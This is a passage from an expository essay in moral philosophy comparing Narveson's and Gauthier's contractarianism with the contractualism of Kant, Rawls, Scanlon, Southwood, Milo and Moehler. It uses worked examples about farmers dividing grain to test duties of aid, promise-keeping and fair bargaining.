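Several critics think that Narveson has given up too much of the idea of a contract. Their essays appear in *Liberty, games and contracts*, edited by Murray (2007), which contains fourteen chapters on Narveson's work and his responses. Sanders points out that ants restrain themselves too, and that each ant would do badly alone. If conditional restraint that benefits everyone is enough for a social contract, then ants have one. Sanders concludes that people have good reasons for restraint, and that talk of a contract adds nothing to those reasons.

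This objection seems right about the word "contract", but it weakens Narveson's argument only a little. He uses agreement to test whether a rule can be justified to the people who have to follow it, and people, unlike ants, ask for justification.

Tibor Machan, a libertarian who believes in natural rights, argues that an agreement binds people only if some moral principle already requires them to keep it. Nobody would blame a member of the Nazi Party for violating its norms, even if he had agreed to them. Nowakowski reports Narveson's reply that every contract implies an obligation to keep it, and points out that this contradicts a view Narveson had taken from Hume.

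Narveson gave a better answer to another contributor, Chris Tucker. He said that contractarians can justify a claim of obligation by showing that people have good reason to do what it requires. Verbeek (2010), in *Review of Liberty, Games and Contracts*, observes that on this view the obligation no longer comes from the contract. Narveson can accept that, but he must then give each person a reason to comply that does not depend on her having agreed.

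Leo Groarke asks why people with deep moral convictions should set them aside when they choose the rules. Narveson replies that the contract cannot take account of both people's interests and their moral views, because those views are not comparable. People can still live by their convictions, as long as they do not force them on others. This will satisfy someone who wants to practise her religion in peace, but not someone who thinks everyone has a duty to feed the hungry, because Narveson holds that she may not impose that conviction.

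### The proviso as the agreed rule

Gauthier imposed the Lockean proviso before bargaining began. In his chapter on the social contract, Narveson instead makes a very similar rule the content of the agreement. He takes Hobbes's instruction to seek peace to mean that people should not make themselves better off by making others worse off. People have reason to accept this limit as long as others do too. The rule therefore covers Mack's two neighbours, who have nothing to offer each other but peace, and Narveson does not need an impartial chooser to justify it.

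But a rule that depends on people's agreement cannot restrict their bargaining positions before they agree to it. Farmer A gets four loads of water by forcing B to dig at gunpoint. B can offer not to retaliate if A stops, but if B is no danger to him, A gains nothing by accepting. Narveson admits this when he writes that the right to liberty belongs to "all and only those for whom peace is preferable to war". He argues that this covers nearly everybody, since almost anyone determined enough can do serious harm. A tyrant safe from retaliation could still refuse to agree, and Narveson could tell the tyrant's victims only that they may fight back.

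### From non-interference to property

A rule against violence protects people's bodies, but Narveson also wants it to protect houses, incomes and coal mines. He defines aggression as intervening in someone's life against their will in a way that leaves them worse off. People can acquire things without aggression by finding them, making them from materials they already own, receiving them as gifts or trading for them. Taking things from an unwilling possessor is aggression. Narveson adds that if the possessor resists, the thief has to attack him to get the goods.

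This explains why a thief may not pull a coat off someone's back, but it is harder to apply to things that nobody is holding. Vallentyne (2007), in *On Original Appropriation*, describes a woman who waters an unowned tree and plans to come back for the apples. While she is away, a man picks some. She returns and uses force to stop him.

The man has not touched her, so she is the first to use force. She is defending her property if the tree is hers, but if it is still unowned, she is attacking someone who has as much right to the apples as she does. A ban on aggression does not settle which, because people have to know who owns the tree before they can tell who the aggressor is.

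Narveson has written that the world is at first "just stuff", with no owners and no moral rules. Vallentyne agrees that nobody owns an apple tree to begin with, but says this leaves open how someone could come to own it. A person might only need to claim it first, or might also have to leave enough and as good for others. Either answer is a moral view about when other people lose their freedom to pick the apples.

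In *Private Property, Coercion, and the Impossibility of Libertarianism*, Schimke (2011) takes the objection further and argues that enforcing property rights violates the right to liberty as Narveson defines it. Narveson distinguishes between preventing an activity and interfering with one. Someone who fences an empty field prevents others from farming it later, whereas someone who tramples a planted field interferes with farming already under way. Schimke replies that this distinction does not establish whether an interference is coercive. If a woman drives away a man who is picking apples, he is already doing something, so on the face of it she is the one who interferes.

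In the Liberty Fund debate, Narveson considered the point that anyone who appropriates a resource takes away other people's freedom to use it. Part of his answer was that a resource's value depends on what people know how to do with it, so dividing up that value would mean dividing up the results of people's work. This is a fair reply to those who want to share the value of oil equally, since oil was worth little before people learned to refine it. It is weaker for a spring of drinking water, which is valuable to anyone who finds it.

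Vallentyne argues in *Peter Vallentyne's Response to Jan Narveson* (2013) that more than one system of property is compatible with the greatest equal freedom from interference. One lets people keep whatever they claim first, and another limits claims so that everyone benefits roughly equally from natural resources. If so, Narveson cannot choose between them by appealing to liberty.

Narveson could instead ask which system everyone would agree to. Nowakowski notes that *The Libertarian Idea* describes a "prior agreement" that establishes property before the market opens. But people who own nothing would have reason to hold out for a generous share in that agreement, so he would face the bargaining problem that Gauthier tried to solve.

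### Dividing the gains

Gauthier also restricts force, but he thinks a fair agreement must regulate how people divide the gains from working together. Narveson requires only that each party accept the deal and that nobody else be made worse off. He doubts that anyone can measure whether two people have benefited equally. If farmers A and B freely agree that A will take nine loads from the well and B one, Narveson has no objection. Gauthier objects because B has given up four of the five loads his field can use, while A has given up only one of a possible ten.

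The two philosophers also disagree about scarcity rent, such as the extra income that Gretzky's rare talent brought him. In Mack's *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent*, fans pay Wilt Chamberlain $250,000 although he would have played for $30,003, so the rent is about $220,000. Gauthier denies that Chamberlain has a right to it, because the scarcity of his talent is an accident to him. Gauthier also holds that people could divide the rent differently without changing how the market works.

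If the fans would have paid up to $300,000, as in Mack's example, the whole gain from the deal is about $270,000. If the fans bargained as one party and every dollar mattered equally to both sides, minimax relative concession would split this gain evenly, so Chamberlain would receive about $165,000 in all. On Narveson's view, he keeps the full $250,000 because he got it without force or fraud, and taking part of it would be aggression.

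Mack thinks the idea of rent is not clear enough for Gauthier's argument. The fans paid $50,000 less than the game was worth to them, so if any return above cost counts as rent, they received rent too. A player may also have spent years practising because he expected a rare skill to pay well, in which case its scarcity was not an accident to him.

Narveson accepts that nobody deserves their natural talents, but denies that everyone should therefore have an equal share of what the talents earn. The argument from desert proves too much, because if people could keep only what they deserved from the start, nobody could keep anything. Gauthier can argue instead that Chamberlain's income is a joint product of his talent and a society that built arenas. Narveson would answer that the people who built the arenas got what they agreed to, and Gauthier would ask whether they would have agreed to those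 terms in a fair bargain.

### When helping the poor benefits everyone

In the fifth step of his argument, Narveson claims that a general duty to help others would not pass everyone's test. Whether such a duty would pass depends on the kind of help it requires. Suppose Ruth harvests 100 sacks of grain a year on a hill that never floods. Sam farms by the river and harvests 12 sacks in a good year, but one year in four a flood destroys his whole crop. He needs 6 sacks a year to survive, and grain does not keep from one year to the next.

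Ruth can offer Sam insurance. He gives her 3 sacks in each good year, and she gives him 6 after a flood. On average, Ruth gains 0.75 of a sack a year and Sam loses the same amount, but he no longer starves after a flood. Both have reason to sign, so nobody needs to force them. Narveson suggests that people could set up insurance networks of this sort for those who fall into desperate need.

Now suppose Sam's land is so poor that he harvests only 4 sacks every year. He can't pay a premium, and he will always be 2 sacks short. A law that made Ruth supply them would take 2 sacks a year from her and give her nothing back, so she would veto it. Narveson says that she does not harm Sam by refusing, because he is no worse off than he was.

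A third case is harder for him. Suppose there are ten rich farmers like Ruth and ten poor ones like Sam, and hunger among the poor leads to a fever, so that each rich farmer loses 3 sacks through missed work. Feeding one poor farmer takes 2 sacks and reduces each rich farmer's loss by 0.3 of a sack. No rich farmer gains by giving 2 sacks himself, whatever the others do. But if all ten give 2 sacks each, the fever never comes, and each ends up 1 sack better off. Each poor farmer gains 2 sacks.

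So a compulsory levy would benefit all twenty people, but voluntary giving would probably fail. Narveson's stated test permits dealings that make some people better off and nobody worse off, and the levy seems to pass. But he also says that taking something against a person's will counts as making her worse off. On that assumption, the levy harms any farmer who objects to paying.

The assumption works well for ordinary trade, where a person's refusal is good evidence that she would lose from the deal. It is unreliable in a prisoner's dilemma. A farmer who refuses to pay may only be hoping that the other nine will pay for her, and she might vote for a levy that bound all ten. Enforcing the ban on theft also means stopping people who would rather be exceptions to a rule that benefits them. A contractarian who accepts enforcement of that ban needs a further reason to reject enforcement of the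 levy.

Real levies rarely benefit everyone who contributes. If one of the ten rich farmers were immune to the fever, she would lose 2 sacks and her veto would count. Contractarians can therefore support compulsory aid that protects the people who contribute to it, but have a harder time supporting aid that only moves grain from Ruth to Sam.

### Why the poor should accept the rules

Sam has a veto too, so Narveson has to show that someone with almost nothing gains by respecting the property of people who have a great deal. Corey Brettschneider defends the welfare state with a related argument, that a system of private property itself requires one. Narveson (2013) sets out to answer him in *Liberty, Property, and Welfare Rights*.

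Narveson's main reply, in his chapter on the social contract, is that everyone is better off under libertarian rules than where anyone may kill anyone. He also argues that the rich usually did not cause other people's poverty, and that poor people can find work by accepting lower wages. He points to China, where living standards rose greatly after the government turned to markets. He claims that societies with heavy compulsory burdens stay so poor that their typical citizens live worse than beggars in free societies.

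The historical claim is much too sweeping, since many rich countries have large welfare states. The argument from wages applies only to people who can work. Even if markets raise most people's incomes, Narveson's own test requires that each person have a reason to agree, including those whose incomes markets do not raise.

The comparison with a war of all against all gives nearly everyone a reason to want peace, but it doesn't show which terms of peace they should choose. Suppose that in the version of the story where Sam harvests 4 sacks a year, Ruth would keep 10 sacks in a war and Sam only 1.

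| | Ruth gets | Sam gets |
|---|---|---|
| War of all against all | 10 | 1 |
| Peace with no duty to help | 100 | 4 |
| Peace with 2 sacks of aid | 98 | 6 |

Both do better under either kind of peace than in a war. Ruth's veto on aid makes sense only if she can count on peace without it. Sam could refuse peace without aid, and Ruth would still be far better off agreeing than fighting. If Sam were a good enough raider to get 5 sacks in a war, he would have no reason to accept peace without aid, and only peace with aid (the last row) would pass both vetoes.

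Critics therefore suspect that libertarians choose the baseline to fit the result. Narveson uses the war of all against all as his baseline when he argues that people should accept the ban on aggression. When he asks whether Ruth may refuse to help Sam, his baseline is the status quo, in which she already has her land and Sam is already hungry. The test that a change should make nobody worse off cannot show which baseline is correct.

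Narveson answers that people today are not in a state of nature. They already live under rules that most of them accept, and they can tell who is peaceable. That is a practical reason to start from existing holdings, since reopening every title would invite conflict. The reason is weaker for Sam, who would benefit from reopening some titles. Narveson could add that war would risk Sam's life as well as his grain, so very few people would be better off fighting. But this shows only that Sam would probably accept bad terms if he had no hope of better ones.

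### What evolutionary models favour

Verbeek reports that many philosophers who work on morality and rational choice have moved to evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviour spreads as people copy whatever succeeds. Contributors to the 2007 collection use it to reach opposite conclusions. Grant Brown presents libertarian morality as an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rivals cannot displace once most people follow it. Murray argues that contractarians are not libertarians, "evolutionarily speaking".

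The ultimatum game shows why the two views might lead to different conclusions. One player proposes how to divide a pie of ten slices, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. An offer of one slice makes both players better off than no deal, so it passes Narveson's test.

But if proposers can find out how people have responded in the past, someone known to refuse anything below four slices will usually get four, because the proposer prefers six slices to none. Someone known to accept any offer will get one. If people imitate those who do well, refusing low offers will spread, and the population will end up enforcing fairer shares than Narveson's rule demands. If proposers know nothing about the other player and always offer one slice, people who refuse get nothing and their habit dies out. In evolutionary models, different rules therefore spread under different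 conditions, including how much people know about each other.

Narveson can reply that the rules people follow are often bad. He distinguishes the morality of a particular community from the rules that reason supports, and he thinks much of everyday morality lacks that support. A habit could spread without anyone having good reason to accept it. But in the ultimatum game, the person who refuses low offers does have a reason, since her reputation gets her four slices instead of one. If Sam could make it known that he would refuse peace on bad terms, he would have the same reason to hold out for his 2 sacks.

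## The Kantian and contractualist alternative: rules owed to each person

On Narveson's view, Sam gets his 2 sacks of grain only if Ruth chooses to give them, or if he can make her believe he would refuse peace without them. Contractualists think his claim should not depend on how much trouble he can cause. They think anyone who wants Sam to live under a rule that leaves him hungry must be able to justify that rule to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, contractarians also expect people to want to justify themselves to others, but only as a strategy for getting others to serve their interests. Contractualists think a moral person wants to justify herself to others for its own sake.

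### Kant, Rawls and Scanlon

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims they could will everyone to adopt. A maxim is the principle behind an act, and it specifies what counts as a good enough reason for acting that way. In one of Kant's examples, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone accepted his maxim, nobody would believe such promises, so he can borrow this way only if other people don't adopt the maxim too.

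Kant's test applies to maxims rather than to acts alone. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives the example of driving through Harvard Square at five every Wednesday morning. If everyone did it, nobody could move, but everyone could accept convenience as a good enough reason to drive there without causing a problem. Kant also expressed his demand as a ban on treating people merely as means. The borrower violates this ban because his plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it. Kant thought the demand bound every rational agent, including one who would profit by ignoring it.

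John Rawls looked for principles that everyone could accept by imagining people choosing them together. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), they choose the basic rules of their society behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their class, talents and idea of a good life. They look after their own interests, but each might turn out to be anyone, so each has to consider how the rules would affect everybody. Rawls argued that they would secure equal liberties first and then allow inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

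Suppose Ruth and Sam do not know which farm they will have. Peace without aid gives one farmer 100 sacks of grain and the other 4, while peace with aid gives them 98 and 6. On Rawls's reasoning they choose aid, because it improves the worst position. The average is 52 sacks either way, so someone who cared only about the average would be indifferent. But Rawls meant his principles for the institutions of a liberal society, not for promises between neighbours.

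The contractors in Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) know who they are. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He asks what people could reasonably reject because, as Suikkanen explains in *Contractualism*, a test of what they actually accept would permit mistreating anyone too modest to complain.

Suikkanen illustrates the test with a practice that mildly amuses the people who do it and does trivial harm each time but serious harm to anyone who suffers it repeatedly. Ringing strangers' doorbells at night and running away would be an example. If everyone accepts a rule permitting it, some people lose sleep for months, whereas if everyone accepts a rule forbidding it, others lose a little fun. Scanlon compares the strongest objection any one person has to each rule. The people who lose sleep have the stronger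 objection, so they can reasonably reject the rule permitting the practice, and ringing the doorbells is wrong.

People can object only on their own behalf, so a thousand pranksters cannot add their small pleasures together to outweigh one person's lost sleep. A victim also cannot object that the prank is wrong, because the test is supposed to explain what makes it wrong.

People can also object to a rule for reasons other than welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lawn that survives as long as nine in ten people keep off it. Someone could reject a rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk there, even if the alternative is that nobody may, because the racist rule fails to respect her status as a person. A contractarian who counted only access to the lawn would have to prefer the racist rule to a total ban, since some people gain and nobody loses.

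### A broken promise under two tests

Suppose Ruth hires a labourer, Ben, to dig a ditch in the autumn and promises him 6 sacks of grain in spring. The ditch is worth 10 sacks to her, and Ben would need 2 to make up for the work of digging it. Each therefore gains 4, which is how Gauthier's rule would divide the benefit. By spring Ben has finished, nobody else knows what Ruth promised, and she could keep the grain.

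First suppose that Ben is skilled at digging ditches, has other offers, and is a good judge of character. If Ruth were the kind of person who cheats, he would have worked elsewhere and she would have no ditch. She is 4 sacks better off for being trustworthy, so Gauthier holds that it is rational for her to pay.

Scanlon reaches the same verdict as Gauthier, but bases it on what Ben can demand of Ruth rather than on what Ruth gains by being trustworthy. People have strong reason to want to be able to give and rely on assurances, and anyone who does not want to be bound can decline to give one. Ben therefore has a stronger objection to a principle that lets Ruth keep the grain than Ruth has to one that makes her pay.

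Now suppose Ben is a hungry stranger who would dig for anyone who offered him food, and nobody would believe him if he complained. Ruth gets her ditch whether or not she is someone who keeps her word. She gains 4 sacks if she pays and 10 if she does not, so a disposition to keep her word to people like Ben leaves her 6 sacks worse off and brings her no benefit. Gauthier's argument now supports a narrower disposition, to keep her word only to people who would have refused to deal with a cheat. On Scanlon's test Ruth must still pay, and Ben's objection is even stronger because he may starve without the grain.

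Gauthier could reply that Ruth would find it hard to hide such a selective disposition. Her other partners might see how she treats Ben and expect the same treatment. This is plausible in a village where people talk, but her partners might also conclude that she cheats only those who can't retaliate, and go on dealing with her.

The two tests can also differ over when Ruth may break her word. Suppose a family in the next valley is starving and the only grain she can spare is what she owes Ben, who this time has enough to eat. Scanlon thinks someone in the family's position could reasonably reject a principle that allowed no exceptions. But promises would be worthless if people could break them whenever someone else would benefit more, so Ben could reject a principle that permitted that. The right principle lies in between, and finding it requires judging how much each exception would weaken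 people's ability to rely on promises. Gauthier's bargainers would accept an exception for emergencies if each expected to gain from it in the long run, but the family's hunger would not count for its own sake if the family had nothing to offer.

Gauthier's theory is more exact than Scanlon's about unfair terms. Suppose Ruth had offered the hungry Ben only 3 sacks. He would gain 1 and she would gain 7, so he would have conceded seven eighths of what he could have gained. Scanlon points out that people can avoid the burden of a promise by not making it, but that has little force when refusing means starving. Scanlon would need a separate principle about taking advantage of someone's need.

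### Is advantage the right kind of reason?

Suppose Ruth pays and explains that trustworthy people do better in the long run. Even if this is true, it seems to be the wrong kind of reason. The objection goes back to the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard's essay *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912). In the version Suikkanen calls Prichard's dilemma, neither of the two ways to explain why people should do what is right is satisfactory. The answer "because it is right" takes the force of morality for granted, while "because others will shun you if you don't" gives a reason, but not the kind people think they have for acting morally.

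Scanlon now thinks Prichard was making a different point. Prichard believed that a person who understands her situation can see immediately, without an argument, what she ought to do, and that no further question remains. Scanlon thinks people can still ask what reason they have to do what they morally ought to do. He and Gauthier both try to answer that question, so Prichard would have thought them both misguided.

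The philosopher Nicholas Southwood develops the objection by considering how people feel after doing wrong. If keeping promises were only a sophisticated way for Ruth to serve her own interests, breaking one would be a mistake like selling her grain the week before the price doubled, and she would regret her folly. But a decent person who had cheated Ben would feel guilty about what she had done to him, and her neighbours would be angry on his behalf, whereas nobody is angry with a farmer for selling too early. Southwood concludes that the Hobbesian account of the moral point of view is "implausibly personal and partial" (quoted in Bocchiola's 2015 review of his work).

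Contractarians reply that the reason for having a rule need not be anyone's motive for following it. As in Gauthier's comparison with friendship, mutual advantage could justify the practice of promising while Ruth gives Ben the grain simply because she owes it to him. Moehler notes that contractarianism allows for moral motives but does not rely on them. Gauthier expected people who cooperate on fair terms to come to care about each other.

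This is a good reply to the complaint about motives, since it allows Ruth to feel guilt that is really about Ben. It does less well at explaining why she owes him anything. *How to Overcome Strawson's Point* discusses Darwall's argument that whether it would be good to blame someone is a different question from whether one has the standing to blame them. Darwall was criticising theories that base morality on what makes the world go best, but this reply faces a similar problem. Ruth may benefit from the capacity for guilt, but this does not show that Ben has a claim on her. If he is the hungry stranger, she does not even benefit, so a contractarian who looked only at her interests would have to say that she would be better off without the guilt.

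Contractarians can still answer that their critics assume what they need to prove, which is that Ben's hunger gives Ruth a reason to pay him whether or not she cares about him.

### What to say to someone who does not care

Scanlon answers that standards which take everyone's reasons into account offer a way of living with others that we have good reason to accept. If Ruth sees nothing attractive in it, he can tell her only that she is overlooking a reason she has. Southwood objects that this answer is not fundamental enough, but Scanlon says he does not see how to go deeper. He finds Kant's attempt to derive morality from rational agency unconvincing, and he describes claims about reasons as bedrock, or perhaps "the shifting sand", on which everyone has to stand.

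Scanlon also thinks "Why be moral?" is misleading, because it draws attention to people who might have to give something up. We should also ask whether those who would benefit from the sacrifice have reason to accept a morality that does not require it. Narveson faces this second question when he expects Sam to respect Ruth's property.

In Scanlon's view, contractarian justification is not interactive, because other people's reasons bear on whether Ruth accepts a rule only if she cares about those people or their behaviour will affect her. One person who does not care about the poor can therefore veto a duty to help them. Scanlon instead weighs Ruth's reasons against Sam's. Since 2 sacks matter far more to Sam than to Ruth, she could not reasonably reject the duty.

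This could require a great deal of her. Suppose Ruth needs 6 sacks to survive and knows of other farmers who are each 2 sacks short. She could feed 47 of them and still have the 6 she needs, and each could say that his hunger matters more than her next 2 sacks. Elizabeth Ashford argues that Scanlon's theory leads to an extremely demanding duty of aid. Ruth can object to the total burden of her gifts as well as to each one, but this may not reduce her duty much while so many people are in serious need. Scanlon accepts that this is a problem for his theory. A contractarian might add that a morality this demanding will not persuade anyone who isn't already committed to it.

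Contractarians can appeal to something the indifferent person already wants, but only when she would lose something by cheating. The reason contractualists offer is the same for everyone, though it will persuade only people who already care about being able to justify themselves.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the philosopher Anita Superson distinguishes the sceptic who asks "Why should I be moral?" from the motive sceptic, who thinks it is enough to act morally whatever one's motive, and from the amoralist, who denies that there are any true moral statements. Superson points out that Gauthier tries to answer only the sceptic who asks for a reason. His theory does not challenge the motive sceptic, since a constrained maximiser who pays Ben without caring about him has done everything it requires. The amoralist would deny that Ruth ought to pay, so a reason for paying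 would not change the amoralist's mind about morality.

### Moral truths as truths about an agreement

An answer to the amoralist needs an account of what moral truths are. Milo (1995), in *Contractarian Constructivism*, proposes that they are truths about what idealised contractors would choose. On this view, lying is wrong if and only if rational people, choosing rules for their society from an impartial point of view, would choose a rule against it. Despite its name, the theory is closer to Rawls's than to Gauthier's, since Milo suggests putting the contractors behind a veil that leaves them only the desires nearly everyone shares, such as the desires to avoid pain and to have love, respect and economic security.

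Milo thinks there are facts about right and wrong, but that they would not exist apart from what the contractors would choose. People can be mistaken about these facts. The contractors might forbid capital punishment, for example, even if nobody has yet found a convincing argument for forbidding it. Milo therefore rejects noncognitivism, the view that someone who calls lying wrong is mainly expressing an attitude. He also disagrees with moral realists who treat wrongness as part of the natural order, something we must believe in to explain what we observe. He objects that people use moral principles to guide behaviour rather than to explain it.

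This also avoids Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. Milo claims that being wrong just is being something the contractors would forbid, much as being water is being H2O. He does not claim that their choice creates an obligation the way a promise does.

Milo thinks these contractors would let people break promises to prevent serious harm, but not to get slightly better results. They would require people to save a life if it meant getting their clothes wet, but not if it meant risking the loss of a limb. On harder questions, such as how much suffering would justify a lie, there may be no correct answer, and different societies could settle the matter by convention.

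Milo disagrees with Gauthier about whether an individual always has reason to do what morality requires. He thinks that people collectively have reason to choose the rules, and that whether a particular person has reason to obey them is a separate question. On this view, Ruth can wrong the hungry Ben by keeping his grain even if she has no reason of her own to pay him. Milo can therefore condemn her where Gauthier's argument fails to, but he has no answer for someone who asks why they should be moral.

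Milo's argument may also seem circular. He begins with clear cases of wrongdoing, such as torture for fun, and says that if the imagined contractors failed to forbid them, we should change our description of the contractors. Milo replies that he assumes torture is wrong and is trying to explain what its wrongness might consist in, not to prove it. That is a reasonable aim. By showing that moral truths need not be mysterious, he can remove one of the amoralist's motives for denying them, but she can still reject the examples he starts from.

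### Southwood's deliberators

Southwood thinks both established theories fail, Gauthier's because it makes morality too self-interested, and Scanlon's because it reverses the order of explanation, since people can reasonably reject a principle because it is immoral. In *A Deliberative Model of Contractualism* (2008), Southwood proposes a third kind of agreement, which depends on neither bargaining nor a prior commitment to equal respect.

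He sets out the theory again in *Contractualism for Us as We Are*. An act is wrong if we would forbid it in a common code that we agreed to live by after deliberating together perfectly. Perfect deliberators are sincere, clear and open with each other. They try to persuade one another, are willing to change their minds, and examine their attitudes and make them consistent. Ruth would bring her actual wants, including her wish to keep the grain, but she would have to state them honestly and give Ben reasons that might persuade him. She could not threaten him, because a threat would give him a reason to submit without persuading him.

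Southwood hopes to derive moral rules from standards that people already accept whenever they reason with others. But Hogan (2016), in *Grounding Deliberative Contractualism*, argues that deliberation already has moral features, so Southwood's theory is circular in the way he says Scanlon's is. The objection has some force, since a person who wonders why she should be honest with Ben may also wonder why she should deliberate honestly with him.

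The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Southwood's 2010 book, *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality*, raises two further problems. People think of themselves as parents, citizens and professionals as well as deliberators, and Southwood does not show why the demands of deliberation should come first when these roles conflict. He also does not show that people with different values would agree on a single code, however well they deliberated.

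Another problem is that rules for perfect deliberators may not suit anyone else. Suikkanen argues that perfect deliberators would have no reason to forbid blackmail, because they would know that none of them would ever commit it. Southwood answers that a rule against blackmail could still help keep people from being tempted and could express what they value, just as a ban on torture expresses respect for persons even where torture is unlikely.

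Southwood takes another version of the problem more seriously. Perfect deliberators might agree to settle every dispute by long discussion among everyone affected, which would be disastrous for people who are short of time and bad at listening. He therefore considers treating the deliberators as advisers. Suppose a squash player is such a bad loser that she would hit her opponent if she went to shake hands. A calmer version of her would shake hands, but would advise the actual player to leave the court and cool off. Similarly, the deliberators would choose rules for people as they are. But Southwood points out that rules that make too many allowances for people's faults may excuse injustice.

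### Bargaining only when shared morality fails

Moehler compromises by limiting where contractarian rules apply. In his two-level theory, people who share moral ideals should settle their disputes by those ideals and need no contractarian argument. Contractarian rules apply only when the parties share no such ideals, the conflict threatens lasting peace, and every other peaceful method, including an appeal to an independent arbitrator, has failed. The parties then share only an interest in peace.

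Moehler asks what rule prudent people would choose for such conflicts if they could not be sure of always being the stronger side. He argues that they would first give everyone enough to survive, if resources allow, and then divide the rest according to bargaining power. He calls this the weak principle of universalization. Like Kant's demand, it applies to everyone in the same way, but Moehler derives it from prudence.

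Suppose two communities are fighting over 20 sacks of grain. Each needs 6 to survive, and bargaining power alone would give the stronger community three quarters of whatever they divide. If they divided all 20 sacks this way, the stronger would get 15 and the weaker 5, which is too little to live on. Under Moehler's rule, each first takes 6. They then divide the other 8 in the same proportion, 6 to the stronger and 2 to the weaker, so the stronger ends up with 12 and the weaker with 8.

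Moehler gives two reasons for the guaranteed minimum. People who can't survive under an agreement will take what they need by force, and a prudent person knows she might be on the weaker side next time. He claims the rule needs no sovereign and no special account of rationality, because cheating threatens the peace that each party values most. But this holds only if each breach endangers the peace. A community that was certain to remain stronger and could easily put down any revolt would have less reason to accept the minimum.

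Limiting contractarian rules in this way weakens the objection that advantage is the wrong kind of reason. If Ruth and Ben share a morality, she can pay him because she promised. Contractarian reasons apply only between people who have no shared moral reasons to offer each other, where it is harder to object that appealing to interests leaves out a better reason.

But bargaining power may itself come from past injustice. In *Contractualism and radical pluralism*, Southwood raises this problem for Ryan Muldoon's view, which bases justice on actual bargains between people with deeply different outlooks. Southwood argues that such bargains can build existing injustice into their terms, and that the losers will look for chances to break them unnoticed. The same could happen under Moehler's rule. If the stronger community has the advantage because it seized the other's land, the weaker one still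 gets only 8 sacks, and the guaranteed minimum doesn't correct the theft.

The stronger side may also gain by refusing to recognise any shared morality. Suppose an arbitrator both communities had trusted would have given them 10 sacks each. The stronger community gets 12 if it rejects the arbitrator and insists that the two sides share no values.

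## Whether altruism is cooperation that pays

The stronger community gains by rejecting the arbitrator only because its members care more about their own grain than about their neighbours'. If they valued a neighbour's sack as highly as their own, an even split would suit them as well as 12 sacks to 8. Most people care about others to some degree, so contractarians have to explain how that concern fits a theory that starts from each person's own interests. One possible explanation is that altruism is really cooperation that benefits the altruist.

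People who say that altruism is cooperation that pays may mean different things. Suppose Ruth gives Sam two sacks of grain. She may be helping him as a strategy, because she expects him to mend her barn in return. She may instead be kind-hearted, and her neighbours may trust her more because of it. Her concern for others is then a disposition that benefits her, although she isn't thinking of the benefit when she gives. Or she may simply want Sam to eat, in the way she wants a dry house, so that his welfare is one of her own preferences. An agent is prosocial if it gives weight to other parties' welfare in its choices.

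Suppose Ruth gives Sam food and he does repairs for her. She can want him to eat for his own sake and also benefit from wanting this. But if she would stop giving him food as soon as the repairs stopped, she was not giving it for his sake.

Of these three ideas, Gauthier defends the profitable disposition in his 1983 lectures, though he means a disposition to cooperate rather than to be kind. He argues that whether someone is an egoist depends on the principle she chooses to act on, whatever her reason for choosing it. An egoist might object that becoming a cooperator is just an effective way to pursue her own interest. For Gauthier, her decision to cooperate is "the egoist's last act as an egoist", because she then acts on a different principle.

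But a constrained maximiser need not feel affection for her partner. If Sam has nothing to offer her, her disposition to cooperate gives her no reason to feed him.

### The liberal individual

In the last chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier describes the liberal individual, who comes to value cooperation for itself. Rodríguez López (2005), in *Homo Economicus e Individuo Liberal*, explains why Gauthier needed this character. Economic man, the calculating agent of economic theory, sees morality as a necessary evil that appeals to him only if he is too weak to impose his own terms or likely to get caught. The liberal individual enjoys taking part in music, sport or politics with others, and welcomes fair terms because they keep these activities free of force and deceit. In *Gauthier's Liberal Individual*, Ripstein (1989) describes this character as economic man with the capacity for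 affection added.

Here Gauthier moves towards treating concern for others, or at least for doing things with them, as one of a person's own preferences. Rodríguez López objects that this removes the dilemma without solving it. Jack gains 1/3 by confessing when Zack keeps silent. If he values acting together with Zack at more than that, he does better by keeping silent too and is not tempted to confess. Rodríguez López is right that the temptation disappears, but the two men would still need to trust each other, because if Zack confesses, there is no joint action for Jack to enjoy and Jack does better by confessing as well.

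Economic man might also ask why he should acquire this taste. One of Gauthier's examples is orchestral music, which no musician can play alone, however many instruments she has mastered. Rodríguez López points out that someone who wants to play in an orchestra already wants to play with other people. In most agreements, people don't want to cooperate for its own sake. Suppose a woman has lost her wallet and promises a taxi driver that she will pay him when they reach her door. She wants to get home, and would be just as glad of a lift from a friend. Even if she loves playing in orchestras, that gives her no reason to pay the driver. Even people who want to take part may not play fair, since someone who joins a poker game for the company can still cheat.

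Gauthier also argues that a capacity to enjoy shared activities makes life richer. Rodríguez López compares this to telling someone who dislikes wine that she is missing a pleasure. That may be good advice, but on Gauthier's own view of rationality nobody is irrational for lacking a taste. His account of the liberal individual is more convincing as a prediction about how people develop when they live on fair terms with each other than as an argument that everyone has reason to become such a person.

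### Should bargainers leave out their affections?

Gauthier's liberal individuals care about one another, but he assumes non-tuism, meaning that the bargainers who set their terms take no interest in each other's interests. He does this partly to protect affectionate people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he wrote in 1984 that sociality "becomes a source of exploitation" if it leads people to accept arrangements that would disadvantage them if they lacked fellow feeling. Women have particular reason to worry about this, because most cultures train girls to put others' well-being before their own.

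*Defending Non-Tuism* (Dimock 1999) supports the exclusion and discusses a bargainer who values another's gains half as much as her own. Suppose Anna, Bea and Carol can produce 12 sacks of grain together and nothing apart, and Carol values each sack Bea gets half as much as one of her own. Carol would still prefer to have all 12 herself, so she claims them all, as Anna and Bea do. The table shows how Gauthier's 1986 rule divides the grain.

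| | Anna | Bea | Carol | Carol's payoff, including her concern for Bea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol's affection left out | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Carol's affection counted | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

When her affection counts, Carol gets less grain because the rule treats Bea's share as partly hers. She ends up worse off even by her own standard, which includes Bea's welfare. Half the grain she loses goes to Anna, whom she does not care about. Dimock concludes that people do better if they keep their affections out of the bargain, though not that they would do better without affections.

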